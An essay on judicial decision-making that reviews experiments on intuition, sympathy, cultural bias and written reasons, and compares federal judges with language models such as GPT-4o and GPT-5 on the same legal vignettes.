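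The other case concerned a police officer who had leaked information he knew was confidential, without knowing that a statute forbade him to disclose it. The judges had to decide whether this ignorance was a defence under a law that punished officials who "knowingly violate" the prohibition. Depending on the version, the officer had warned either a centre that provided information about abortion or one that counselled women against it that a job applicant was on the other side of the abortion debate. Neither the identity of the centre nor that of the desert workers affected what the statutes meant.

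Members of the public divided along cultural lines in how they read a statute, and law students were only slightly less divided. Judges and lawyers with different outlooks reached much the same answers, whichever group the case involved. But the judges disagreed about climate change and marijuana in the same pattern as the public, so whatever protected their reading of a statute did not extend to questions outside the law.

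Kahan and colleagues accepted Llewellyn's idea of situation sense, which they understood as a form of pattern recognition. A strong chess player sees a good position without calculating every continuation, and a doctor who recognises a likely disease knows which tests to order. In the same way, a trained lawyer notices that a water container is meant for reuse and pays little attention to who will drink from it. Howard Margolis, whose work on expert judgment they relied on, thought that experts train this perception through conscious reasoning when they review their successes and failures. In his view, the perception in turn helps them see where to start reasoning.

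This conflicts with the intuitive-override model, in which intuition causes most errors and deliberation corrects them. Studies of the public suggest that deliberation may not correct partisan bias. People who score highest on tests of careful reasoning are often the most divided about climate change and gun control, apparently because they are better at defending their own side. Judges score well above the public on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so if they had only deliberation to rely on, one might expect them to be more partisan than other people when interpreting statutes.

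However, the experiment does not show that the judges relied on intuition. They may have ignored the aid workers' cause because they recognised the type of problem at once, or because they went through the statute word by word, and the design does not distinguish the two. The judges' agreement also does not prove that they were right, since people with the same training can share a mistake. The law students may have differed from the lawyers because they lacked experience, or because people who stay in practice differ in other ways from those who start law school.

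The study also used only two cases, and one of them was a mild test. Kahan and his co-authors report that when the officer had warned the centre that offered abortion advice, 52% of one cultural group and 53% of its opposite found a violation. The two groups diverged only when the centre opposed abortion, so judges could look impartial in that case without having to resist much cultural bias.

Kahan and colleagues also criticised some of the evidence that sympathy sways judges. In one case from *Heart Versus Head*, a man charged with possessing marijuana had obtained a doctor's statement only after his arrest. The statement was a defence if it came in time and described a "serious or debilitating" condition. Judges dismissed the charge 84% of the time when the defendant was an accountant dying of bone cancer and 54% of the time when he was a 19-year-old with occasional mild seizures. But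 the young man's doctor had written that his illness was not debilitating, so some of the judges who ruled against him may simply have applied the statute. The debtor's reason for travelling was also relevant to whether she intended to defraud the bank, as Wistrich and colleagues conceded. The passport case is stronger evidence, because the defendant's motive was irrelevant to whether pasting a visa into a passport is forgery.

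The two sets of results are compatible. Judges seem to resist loyalties that divide them but respond to sympathies nearly everyone shares. Democratic and Republican judges both preferred the father to the cartel's man. Other judges on a panel are therefore more likely to notice a colleague's politics than a sympathy they also feel.

### What a one-page case can show

All of these experiments used vignettes, short invented cases that a judge reads and decides on the spot. Researchers can assign different versions to judges at random, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the detail they changed. In real cases, sympathetic litigants may also have better lawyers or stronger claims, and researchers can't fully separate those effects from the effect of sympathy.

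A judge deciding a hypothetical case at a conference has no lawyers to question, no clerk to check the law and no colleague to persuade, and nobody goes to prison if she is wrong. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledged that their litigants were unusually good or bad and their legal questions unusually close, while most real cases have clearer answers. They also allowed only a few possible rulings. A real judge might convict the dying accountant and suspend his sentence, which would satisfy both the statute and her sympathy. These features probably exaggerated the effects. But a frightened student in the courtroom is likely to arouse more feeling than a written description of one, so the experiments may also have understated the effects in some ways.

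Two later experiments gave federal judges most of an hour and much fuller materials. The defendant's character influenced rulings in a war crimes appeal, but sympathy had no detectable effect in a choice-of-law case. Sympathy therefore probably does influence judges, but far from consistently.

Researchers can also learn little from the vignettes about how a judge reached her answer. They infer that she relied on intuition because she made a particular kind of error, but slow thinking can produce the same error. Guthrie and colleagues granted that hindsight bias is partly deliberative, since people who know the outcome reinterpret the earlier events. The results also describe groups rather than individual judges. If awards rise by half overall when judges see a high figure, some judges may have doubled their awards while others ignored the figure.

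### Conditions for skilled intuition

Kahan's chess players have excellent intuitions, unlike the judges who valued the teacher's arm. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain such differences. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, and Klein for studying how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence can't replace either condition, as shown by the judges who were sure, wrongly, that the ball cost ten cents.

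Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, had made a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments, which Guthrie and colleagues applied to courts. A professional tennis player learns in a kind environment because she sees within a second where the ball landed. An emergency room doctor learns in a wicked one because she treats patients, sends them home or to another ward, and seldom finds out whether she was right.

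Guthrie and colleagues thought that judges mostly resemble the doctor. Appeals should correct them, but many cases settle before the appeals court rules, and the ruling may come years later, when the judge has forgotten the details or moved to other work. Appeals courts also defer to trial judges on many questions, so an affirmance may mean only that the decision was tolerable. Lawyers rarely criticise a judge to her face, and she can dismiss a losing lawyer's complaint as resentment at losing. She also suffers little from her own errors, which mostly harm the litigants.

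Judges do several different jobs, however, and learn more from some of them than from others.

**Sentencing.** A judge who puts a burglar on probation will probably hear nothing more of him unless he commits another crime and returns to her court. Her memory will therefore contain too many lenient sentences that failed, which may make her harsher than the facts justify. She also never learns how an offender would have done with a different sentence. She does learn from lawyers, guidelines and colleagues what other judges impose, so she may know the usual sentence for a burglary very well, though no later event can show her that it is just. That knowledge depends on contact with other judges' decisions, and the New York magistrates whose discharge rates varied so widely probably had little of it.

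Judges decide every day whether a witness is telling the truth, and they almost never find out whether they were right. Unless something like a video or a phone record settles the matter, the judge's own finding becomes the official version of events, and she has no reason to doubt it. The signs of honesty are also unreliable. Hutcheson thought that the smartest liars made satisfactory witnesses, and if he was right, a judge who trusts such witnesses will keep making the same error without noticing. Guthrie and colleagues thought that a judgment made while watching a witness might still beat one made days later from fading memory. They also warned that an attractive face could bias the immediate judgment, in which case some delay would help. A judge may notice something real in a witness's manner, but her long experience is weak evidence that she does.

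Case management offers much better conditions for reliable intuition. A judge who sets deadlines, estimates the length of a trial or guesses which disputes will settle can see within weeks or months whether she was right. She does this hundreds of times, and lawyers' delays follow familiar patterns, so her feeling that a case needs a firm trial date is probably worth acting on. In some courts, however, one judge handles only the first hearings and never sees the result, so she doesn't get this feedback. Even a judge who sees a case through to settlement learns only that the parties agreed, not whether the terms were fair, so her skill at settling cases may come partly from anchoring.

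**Interpreting the law on appeal.** An appeals judge quickly learns whether the other members of the panel find her reading of a statute convincing, and she has had such reactions from teachers, opposing lawyers and other judges since law school. Legal argument is also regular enough that trained people often agree, as the judges and lawyers did about the water containers. Her sense of which readings other lawyers will accept is therefore likely to be good. She has less chance to learn which readings work well for the people who must live under them. Guthrie and colleagues note that judges, unlike legislators, usually do not learn how a decision affected later conduct. When the law is uncertain and two readings are both respectable, her training has taught her less about which to choose.

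Llewellyn's confidence in situation sense thus seems justified for recurring disputes that lawyers know well, and much less so for unusual ones. The quality of a judge's intuition may also depend on what she did before. A former commercial lawyer, unlike a judge who has spent her whole career in criminal courts, has seen what happens to small businesses after a contract fails. Even with the same number of years on the bench, the two could have intuitions of very different quality about the same lease.

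Guthrie and colleagues wanted judges to check their intuition rather than give it up. They recommended Hogarth's example of a dermatologist who recognises a growth at a glance, then goes through a mental checklist in case he is wrong. Judges could do the same, they argued, especially where feedback is poor. They also suggested more time for each decision, a recess before important rulings on evidence, training in statistics, and more written opinions, which might expose a weak hunch.

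Poor feedback weakens deliberation as well as intuition, which leaves a gap in the argument for preferring deliberation. A doctor's checklist for assessing growths works because researchers followed up thousands of them and found out which features mattered. A judge who reasons slowly about a witness's honesty is no more likely to learn later whether she was right than one who decides at a glance, and her careful reasons may rest on untested beliefs about liars. Checking an intuition against a list helps most when the list contains knowledge the judge could not get from experience, such as the arithmetic in a falling-barrel case or the rules on searching a car.

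## Does writing out the reasons improve a decision?

Guthrie and colleagues hoped that judges who wrote more opinions would find the weak points in their hunches. Many judges believe that writing has this effect, and they say "it won't write" of a decision that seemed right when they voted but that they could not justify in an opinion. Writing can also make a judge compare her case with others that the same explanation would cover. But a judge who is already sure of the result may write only to defend it, in which case a long and careful opinion is poor evidence that she tested her view.

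### Opinions that "won't write"

*Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes several people on how writing can expose weak reasoning. Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, described reading the briefs, studying the record, and deciding whether to affirm or reverse, then finding that he could not write an acceptable opinion that reached that result. Richard Posner, another appeals judge, observed that reasoning which seemed sound in the head "may seem half-baked when written down", partly because a writer begins to wonder how readers will react.

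Suppose the judge in the housing case plans to rule for the tenant with the leaking roof, and remembers a precedent about leaks. When she looks it up to quote it, she finds that the landlord in that case had ignored three written complaints. The tenant in her case never complained. She didn't notice this problem until she began writing out her reasons. She may now change the result, look for another ground, or decide that complaints don't matter and explain why.

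Oldfather looked to psychology for an explanation. People have far more in mind at any moment than they can put into words, so a view can feel complete even though a step is missing. A writer can examine words on paper without having to remember them. The writing researchers Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished "knowledge telling", in which a writer sets down what she already knows, from "knowledge transforming", in which trouble with the wording makes her rethink the subject. For example, a writer who stops to define a term for her readers may find that she doesn't clearly understand it herself.

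According to Oldfather, the rethinking usually changes the grounds of a decision rather than the winner. A court may rule for a defendant because he took reasonable care, or because the plaintiff's own carelessness bars the claim. The defendant wins either way, but future defendants need to know which reason the court relied on. Oldfather therefore doubts that reaching and justifying a decision are separate stages, except in easy cases, and thinks a decision is incomplete until its justification is complete.

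This evidence comes largely from judges' memories, and judges remember the opinions that wouldn't write. A wrong decision that was easy to write up leaves no such memory, so nobody can tell from these reports how many errors writing misses. An opinion won't write when the judge cannot support the result with materials that other lawyers would accept. In hard cases where the law is open to interpretation, a judge could write a respectable opinion for either side, so writing one won't settle which of two defensible readings of "habitable" she should adopt.

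Sometimes an opinion is easy to write and the result still seems wrong. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes a study of twelve British judges, five of them from the Supreme Court, whose members typically write their own judgments. One judge described seeing that "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going" and needing a practical, humane result. This judge let a sense of the right result correct the argument, whereas Rubin changed his first view through writing. Most good judges presumably do both, but neither account explains whether to trust the written reasoning or the sense of the right result when they conflict.

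### Reasons as commitments

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Schauer pointed out that a reason is normally more general than the result it supports. If a judge holds that an apartment is uninhabitable because water comes into the bedroom, her reason also covers apartments where the water comes through a rotten window frame or from an upstairs neighbour's overflowing bath. Schauer thought that by stating a reason she commits herself, at least provisionally, to deciding those cases the same way. She may later make an exception, but she will need grounds for it. If she had simply announced that the tenant won, she could decide the next case as she liked.

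A judge can test her reason on other cases before she signs the opinion. The overflowing bath might persuade her that water alone is not enough, and that she was really troubled by a landlord who knew about the leak and did nothing. This check works even where the law is open, because she is comparing her reason with her own view of other cases and doesn't need a precedent to show that it is wrong. It also resembles Llewellyn's request that judges describe the type of situation they thought they were dealing with.

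However, some decisions depend on so many particulars that any general reason misdescribes them. Schauer thought that giving reasons was best suited to decisions in which generality is desirable. A trial judge who excludes a gruesome photograph may have considered its size, the two photographs she has already admitted, and how the jurors reacted to them. The reason "the photograph is gruesome" would also apply to many photographs that she would admit. If she must give a reason, she may choose one that she is willing to follow in later cases, even if it played little part in this one. American practice makes some allowance for this, since judges need not explain every ruling on evidence and juries usually give no reasons. But a federal judge who tries a case without a jury must state her findings of fact, aloud or in writing.

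In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) report four preregistered experiments that tested whether people who must give reasons are less willing to depart from a formal legal rule when it conflicts with fairness to the parties. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, which summarises the research, judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow the formal rule more closely and rely less on equity.

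Schauer's argument helps explain the result. A tenant might lose her right to renew a lease because she sent the notice a day late, from a hospital bed. A judge who only has to announce a result might excuse her, but one who has to explain it needs a reason that excuses her without excusing everyone who was busy or forgetful. It is much easier to write that the deadline had passed. Whether the stricter ruling is better depends on the rule. Landlords have a good argument for enforcing the deadline because they need to know when they can offer an apartment to somebody else, but a one-day delay may have harmed nobody. The research shows more clearly how writing out reasons changes rulings than whether it improves them.

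### Writing before and after the decision

If writing makes judges stick more closely to legal grounds, it might also protect litigants from a judge's dislike. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this in three experiments on serving Chinese judges. In the first, Liu gave some judges a stimulus designed to make them dislike the defendant. Liu also required some judges to write their reasons before deciding. The judges who wrote first were significantly less affected by their dislike.

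In the second experiment, judges had to deliberate for a period before deciding, and this reduced the bias about as much as writing did. So the judges in the first experiment may have benefited mainly from the extra time. If so, a short recess could replace a written opinion with much less work. But a judge who has to think about a case may well compose reasons in her head, in which case both groups were doing much the same thing.

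The third experiment reversed the procedure and let judges delegate the writing of reasons, as American judges often do with law clerks, and this reinforced the bias. Perhaps judges feel less need to have good reasons when they know somebody else will supply them. The finding is awkward for busy courts. Oldfather notes that the federal appeals courts received 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003, and that most judges now edit opinions that clerks have drafted. If the benefit of an opinion comes from the effort of writing it, much of that benefit now goes to the clerk instead of the judge.

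Liu's results apply most directly to judges who write before they decide, and appeals judges normally decide first. The Chinese setting may also matter. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment*, some judges there write as little as possible because a longer judgment gives the parties and the appeals court more mistakes to find, and many judges in the lowest courts have largely forgotten how to present reasons. A requirement to write may have disrupted their routine more than it would disrupt that of a judge who writes opinions every week.

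The federal judges in the war crimes appeal wrote reasons, but the defendant's character still influenced their decisions. In that experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's judgment differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Someone reading only these opinions would have wrongly concluded that the precedent mattered and the defendant's character did not.

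The judges need not have been lying, since they may not have known what had influenced them. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) first confirmed, again with serving Chinese judges, that factors outside the law can sway a decision. They then found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise such a decision. For example, a judge who dislikes a defendant can read a statutory term broadly or give more weight to doubtful evidence, and each step will look like ordinary legal reasoning.

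Judges also leave legitimate influences out of their written reasons. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most said in surveys that precedent played little or no role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave some of them a realistic case to decide and tracked what they read. The judges typically opened the earlier cases before the statutes and spent longer on them. Precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly, but they rarely mentioned it, even though many lawyers would think following it good practice. A judge's written reasons therefore depend partly on what her legal system allows her to cite.

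### Strawberry jam

The evidence that giving reasons can make a judgment worse comes mostly from outside the law. In the best-known example, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the others wrote about why they chose their university subject, and everyone rated the jams (MIT Press Reader, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*). The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For students who had analysed them, the correlation was only 0.11.

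In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Wilson and Schooler asked some to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who analyse their reasons give too much weight to whatever they can easily put into words, such as how chunky a jam is. People who evaluate every feature make more moderate judgments and distinguish less between the options. A judge working through a long multi-factor test could likewise find something to say for each side on every factor and lose sight of the one that ought to settle the case.

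The MIT Press Reader gives several reasons for caution about the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams and then explained their reactions from memory. In an early version, students who gave their reasons right after each taste agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five of these students. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written, in order to look consistent. That would make the experiment a worse test of introspection but arguably a better model of a court, because a judge who publishes reasons has a strong incentive to make her ruling match them.

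Expertise probably reduces the damage. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) note that thinking about reasons is especially likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason comes easily to mind. A bankruptcy judge who has ruled on hundreds of similar debts knows her subject far better than a student tasting jam does, but a newly appointed judge with her first patent case may be closer to the student.

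The harm from explaining a decision may depend on the kind of task. Mcmackin and Slovic (2000) tested this in a laboratory study, *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, and Oldfather describes experiments which suggest that the task does matter. People who talked through the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move discs between pegs under strict rules, did better than people who worked in silence. But people who had to explain their thinking did worse on riddles that depend on a sudden insight. In one, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs, and he escapes by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. Careful arithmetic about the rope's length doesn't lead to the answer, which is that he unravelled it lengthwise.

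Two experiments on writing are closer to what judges do. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found that people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by the way a choice was worded. This is encouraging, since lawyers choose wording that favours their side. But when Sieck and other colleagues asked people to justify in writing whether two stories were analogous, those people relied more on surface similarities and missed the deeper ones. Judges apply precedent largely by analogy. In the case of the electric bicycle, a judge can easily write that the bicycle, like the moped, has a motor, but will find it harder to explain why the wheelchair is the better comparison, even if the judge is right to think so.

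Oldfather also relied on the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis's theory that people make better complex choices if they take in the information and then turn their attention elsewhere. In an early experiment, 60% of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who thought hard about the choice. The theory would have supported Hutcheson's brooding, but it has not held up well. The experiments in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* found no benefit from unconscious thought, and in a later study of almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option however they went about it. Some experiments on justification have also found little effect. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify how they reached their judgments were no more or less accurate, but they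 were less confident, whereas Oldfather had feared that writing would make judges too confident.

Oldfather thinks that writing improves most legal decisions or leaves them unchanged, but that it may harm some that depend heavily on context, such as whether a piece of evidence is more prejudicial than useful. He compares these to recognising a face, which people do worse after trying to describe it. For such decisions, he suggests that a judge write something like a checklist, recording the factors she considered without trying to state how much weight she gave each one.

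A checklist would show that the judge had looked at the right things, but a judge who disliked a litigant could produce the same list, so it would give the losing side little to challenge. Oldfather also concedes that a judge may not know in advance whether writing will help or harm a particular decision. He adds that the psychological studies used tasks on which some answers were clearly better than others, so they offer little guidance on what a rule of law should be.

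The harm also depends on the quality of the judgment that the reasons replace. The students who rated the jams without analysing their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, so analysing reasons could make the ratings worse. Judges learn little from experience in court about how to tell whether a witness is honest, so writing out reasons can do less harm to that judgment than to decisions about managing a case.

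### Why a finished opinion sounds so sure

Judges often begin to write with a lopsided view of the arguments. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that the facts and premises lead a judge toward a conclusion, and that the emerging conclusion changes how she sees them. Suppose the judge with the electric bicycle thinks at first that the wheelchair and the moped are about equally good comparisons. As she starts to favour letting the bicycle into the park, its quietness begins to seem important and its motor a technicality. By the time she decides, the wheelchair case looks like the obvious precedent, although she has learned nothing new about either comparison.

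In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) asked college students to rate how far they agreed with a number of legal arguments, each presented alone. The students then read a complex case in which the same arguments conflicted, and rated them again. Earlier research had shown that people's ratings move into line with their decision. Simon and colleagues found that this happened even before the students committed to a decision, so the change was not just a way of justifying a decision they had already made.

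Simon, Stenstrom and Read later described the same pattern in *The Coherence Effect*. As people move toward a conclusion, the considerations supporting it come to seem stronger and those supporting the losing option weaker. This probably helps people reach decisions, since someone who kept finding both sides equally persuasive might never finish. For a judge, though, it makes writing a weaker check on her decision. By the time she drafts the opinion, the precedent that ought to trouble her already seems easy to distinguish, so she may have little difficulty writing an opinion that she could not have written at the start.

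It also means that an opinion can sincerely present a close case as a clear one, a problem discussed in *Judicial Overstating* (2013). The losing side reads that its best argument has little merit, and later courts may treat the question as more settled than it was. Judges have other reasons to sound certain, such as keeping a colleague's vote or discouraging an appeal, so a reader can't tell how much of the confidence the judge felt. Simon and colleagues could see the change in their students only because they had earlier ratings to compare. Courts keep no such record, but a judge could make one for her own use by noting how strong each argument seemed before she formed a view.

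### When the reasons do some work

Written reasons are most likely to check a judge's intuition when she writes them herself, before her view is firm, on a question where a statute or precedent could show her to be wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, the opinion may still guide later courts and inform the parties, but it is a weaker check on the judge. Written reasons displace her intuition when she has noticed something real but can't easily put it into words, so she relies on a more convenient ground. That is a loss if she learned from experience to notice it, and possibly a gain if it was only sympathy. Written reasons merely justify her intuition when the result is already fixed and the law leaves enough room to defend it, as the opinions in the war crimes appeal seem to have done.

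Appeals courts work under fairly unfavourable conditions by this standard, because their judges vote before anyone writes and rely heavily on clerks' drafts. But a panel judge who was never persuaded still finds the losing arguments strong, and she may notice a weak step in the draft that its author can no longer see. The experiments on writing tested judges and students who worked alone, so they probably understate how much writing an opinion can correct a decision when colleagues read the draft.

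## Do language models favour reasons that can be written down?

The opinions in the war crimes appeal discussed precedent but not the defendant's character, although his character had influenced the judges' votes. Language models learn about judging largely from published opinions and other legal writing, so their answers might depend mainly on the reasons judges write down. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested this by giving language models the materials that federal judges had read in two experiments.

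### The war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn had adapted a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had given substantial support to an allied army that committed atrocities against civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

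Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Each judge also received one of two earlier, non-binding appeal decisions. One held specific direction unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the other held it necessary, which supported reversal. The 31 judges had 55 minutes to read the file, vote and write a paragraph of reasons.

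Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same task to 91 students from elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The precedent affected the students' votes, but the defendant's character did not.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then put the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgment alone was longer than GPT-4o could take in at once, so the researchers first had it summarise the judgment and the precedent. It received the agreed facts, the briefs and the statute word for word. The approximate shares below are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

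| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges upholding conviction | Students | GPT-4o runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (remorseless) | conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (remorseful) | reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (remorseless) | reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Most of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row, where the precedent supported convicting a man who had since worked for peace. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges voted to reverse it. In the other three versions, GPT-4o and the judges were within 16 percentage points of each other.

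Overall, the judges upheld Vuković's conviction 93% of the time and Horvat's 56%. This gap is smaller than the one Spamann and Klöhn first reported because Posner and Saran used data corrected for three judges who had voted to reverse while giving reasons to uphold. GPT-4o upheld Vuković's conviction slightly less often than Horvat's. When the precedent supported reversal instead of conviction, the rate of upholding fell from 98% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 92% to about 60% for the students. The judges' rate rose, the opposite of what following precedent would produce, but this was probably chance because each version had only about eight judges.

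GPT-4o responded to precedent less strongly than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect that it was biased toward upholding convictions, since most real appeals fail and the texts it learned from would reflect that.

The researchers also counted what the written explanations mentioned. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations and the statute in 76%, but never mentioned policy, meaning the ruling's effect on future behaviour. The judges cited precedent in 61%, the statute in 34% and policy in 16%. The students cited precedent about as often as the judges but mentioned policy in 63% of their explanations. The judges' explanations averaged 93 words, compared with 145 for GPT-4o. Adjusting for length narrows the gap between them in citing precedent but does not close it.

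The judges, the students and GPT-4o never mentioned sympathy, though it had affected only the judges' votes. The students wrote about policy more than anyone and still followed the precedent, so counting how often a reason appears in writing is a poor guide to what decided a vote.

Having to explain its decisions does not seem to have made GPT-4o more formalist. Posner and Saran ran a version of their experiment that asked only for a decision, and the results were much the same. The duty to give reasons pushed people toward the formal rule in Katz and Zamir's experiments, but GPT-4o favoured the formal rule without it.

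### Attempts to make GPT-4o judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o into voting as the federal judges had. They asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, and it predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. They told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. In its explanations, it then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. Its votes came slightly closer to the judges' overall, but only because it stopped following the precedent.

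Another attempt used an article by Lon Fuller, who also devised the war memorial example. In *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their group, and five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. Given the article, GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the conviction in Horvat's appeal, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. These predictions fitted the judges' philosophies reasonably well.

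The researchers next told GPT-4o to decide the case itself using each of these philosophies in turn, and it upheld the conviction every time. When told to take a legal realist approach, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare but used them to defend the existing rule. It could write in a realist's vocabulary and describe how a realist might reach a different result, but it did not reach a different result itself.

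When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right, its answers followed the precedent even more closely than before, but also varied with the defendant's character. They present this as the only prompt that made GPT-4o sensitive to sympathy, as the judges were. By their own description, however, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful defendant, the reverse of what the judges did. A final prompt, which asked GPT-4o to act as a subject in a social science experiment, had no such effect.

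A simple instruction did not make GPT-4o judge like the federal judges, though another instruction might have worked. The judges' decisions were also partly noise, since matching all 31 judges exactly would have meant upholding Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him.

### A car accident and two states' laws

Critics of the first study pointed out that a war crimes appeal is far from a federal judge's normal work. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a much more ordinary case and 50 minutes to decide it. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

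The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so Wyoming and South Dakota courts should have reached opposite results on the same accident. The researchers also varied which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

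Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, and Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law did. About 52% of the judges chose the law the researchers had designated as correct. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the complete materials to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, 25 times in each of the eight versions. GPT-5 chose the designated law in all 200 runs.

| Court | Accident in | Designated law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
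|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges' choices had little to do with the designated law. About three in ten chose Kansas law, and so applied the cap, whether the designated law was that of Kansas (9 of 28 judges) or Nebraska (10 of 33).

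In a draft of the study, Klerman and Spamann (2021) were surprised that many judges gave full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. Posner and Saran think the judges may have found the cap unjust. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. This objection differs from sympathy, because a judge who believes that victims should receive full compensation will believe it whether the victim is a drug dealer or a paramedic. The judges applied the cap 8 percentage points less often than the law required under Wyoming's rule, and 17 points less often under South Dakota's standard. That difference fits the usual view that standards leave judges more room, though only 13 judges decided under the rule.

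The judges who avoided the cap seldom wrote that they objected to it. Both Wyoming judges who refused to apply Kansas law relied on a public policy exception. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law where Kansas law was the designated answer, and none mentioned the cap. Nine wrote that the parties lived in different states. That was true only because the defendant had moved after the accident, and the test looks at where people lived when it happened. Some of these judges may have misread the test, and others may have accepted the mistake readily because it led to a result they preferred. Their opinions don't show which.

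Posner and Saran had earlier run the same case on GPT-4o, which gave 21 wrong answers in this version. In 12 of them it made the same mistake about where the parties lived, and in 7 it mentioned as part of its reasoning that Nebraska had no cap. GPT-4o thus wrote down a consideration that the judges left out, though they probably shared it. However, in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

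Other models varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, chose the designated law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Two models were right only half the time. In every run, one of these, GPT-4.1, chose the law of the state where the parties had lived, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A judge who repeated the question would have received the same answer each time, and might reasonably have taken that as a sign of reliability. Both Llama models in the study tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges had.

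### Was it an error to depart from the South Dakota standard?

Calling the judges' rulings errors assumes that the law gave one answer. Wyoming's rule did, apart from the public policy exception, but Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's did.

Suppose the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska. South Dakota follows the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law, which tells courts to consider four contacts:

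- the place of the injury, which is Kansas;
- the place of the conduct that caused it, also Kansas;
- the place where the parties live, which is Nebraska;
- the place where their relationship is centred, also Nebraska.

The contacts divide evenly, but a comment in the Restatement favours Nebraska. Under that comment, when both parties live in the same state, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship to the question of damages, particularly if their relationship is centred there. The judges' materials included two decisions of South Dakota's highest court that followed this comment. In one, a passenger from South Dakota fell from the steps of a South Dakota company's bus in Missouri, and the court applied South Dakota law. In the other, one Nebraska resident sued another over a defamatory letter sent to South Dakota, and the court applied Nebraska law.

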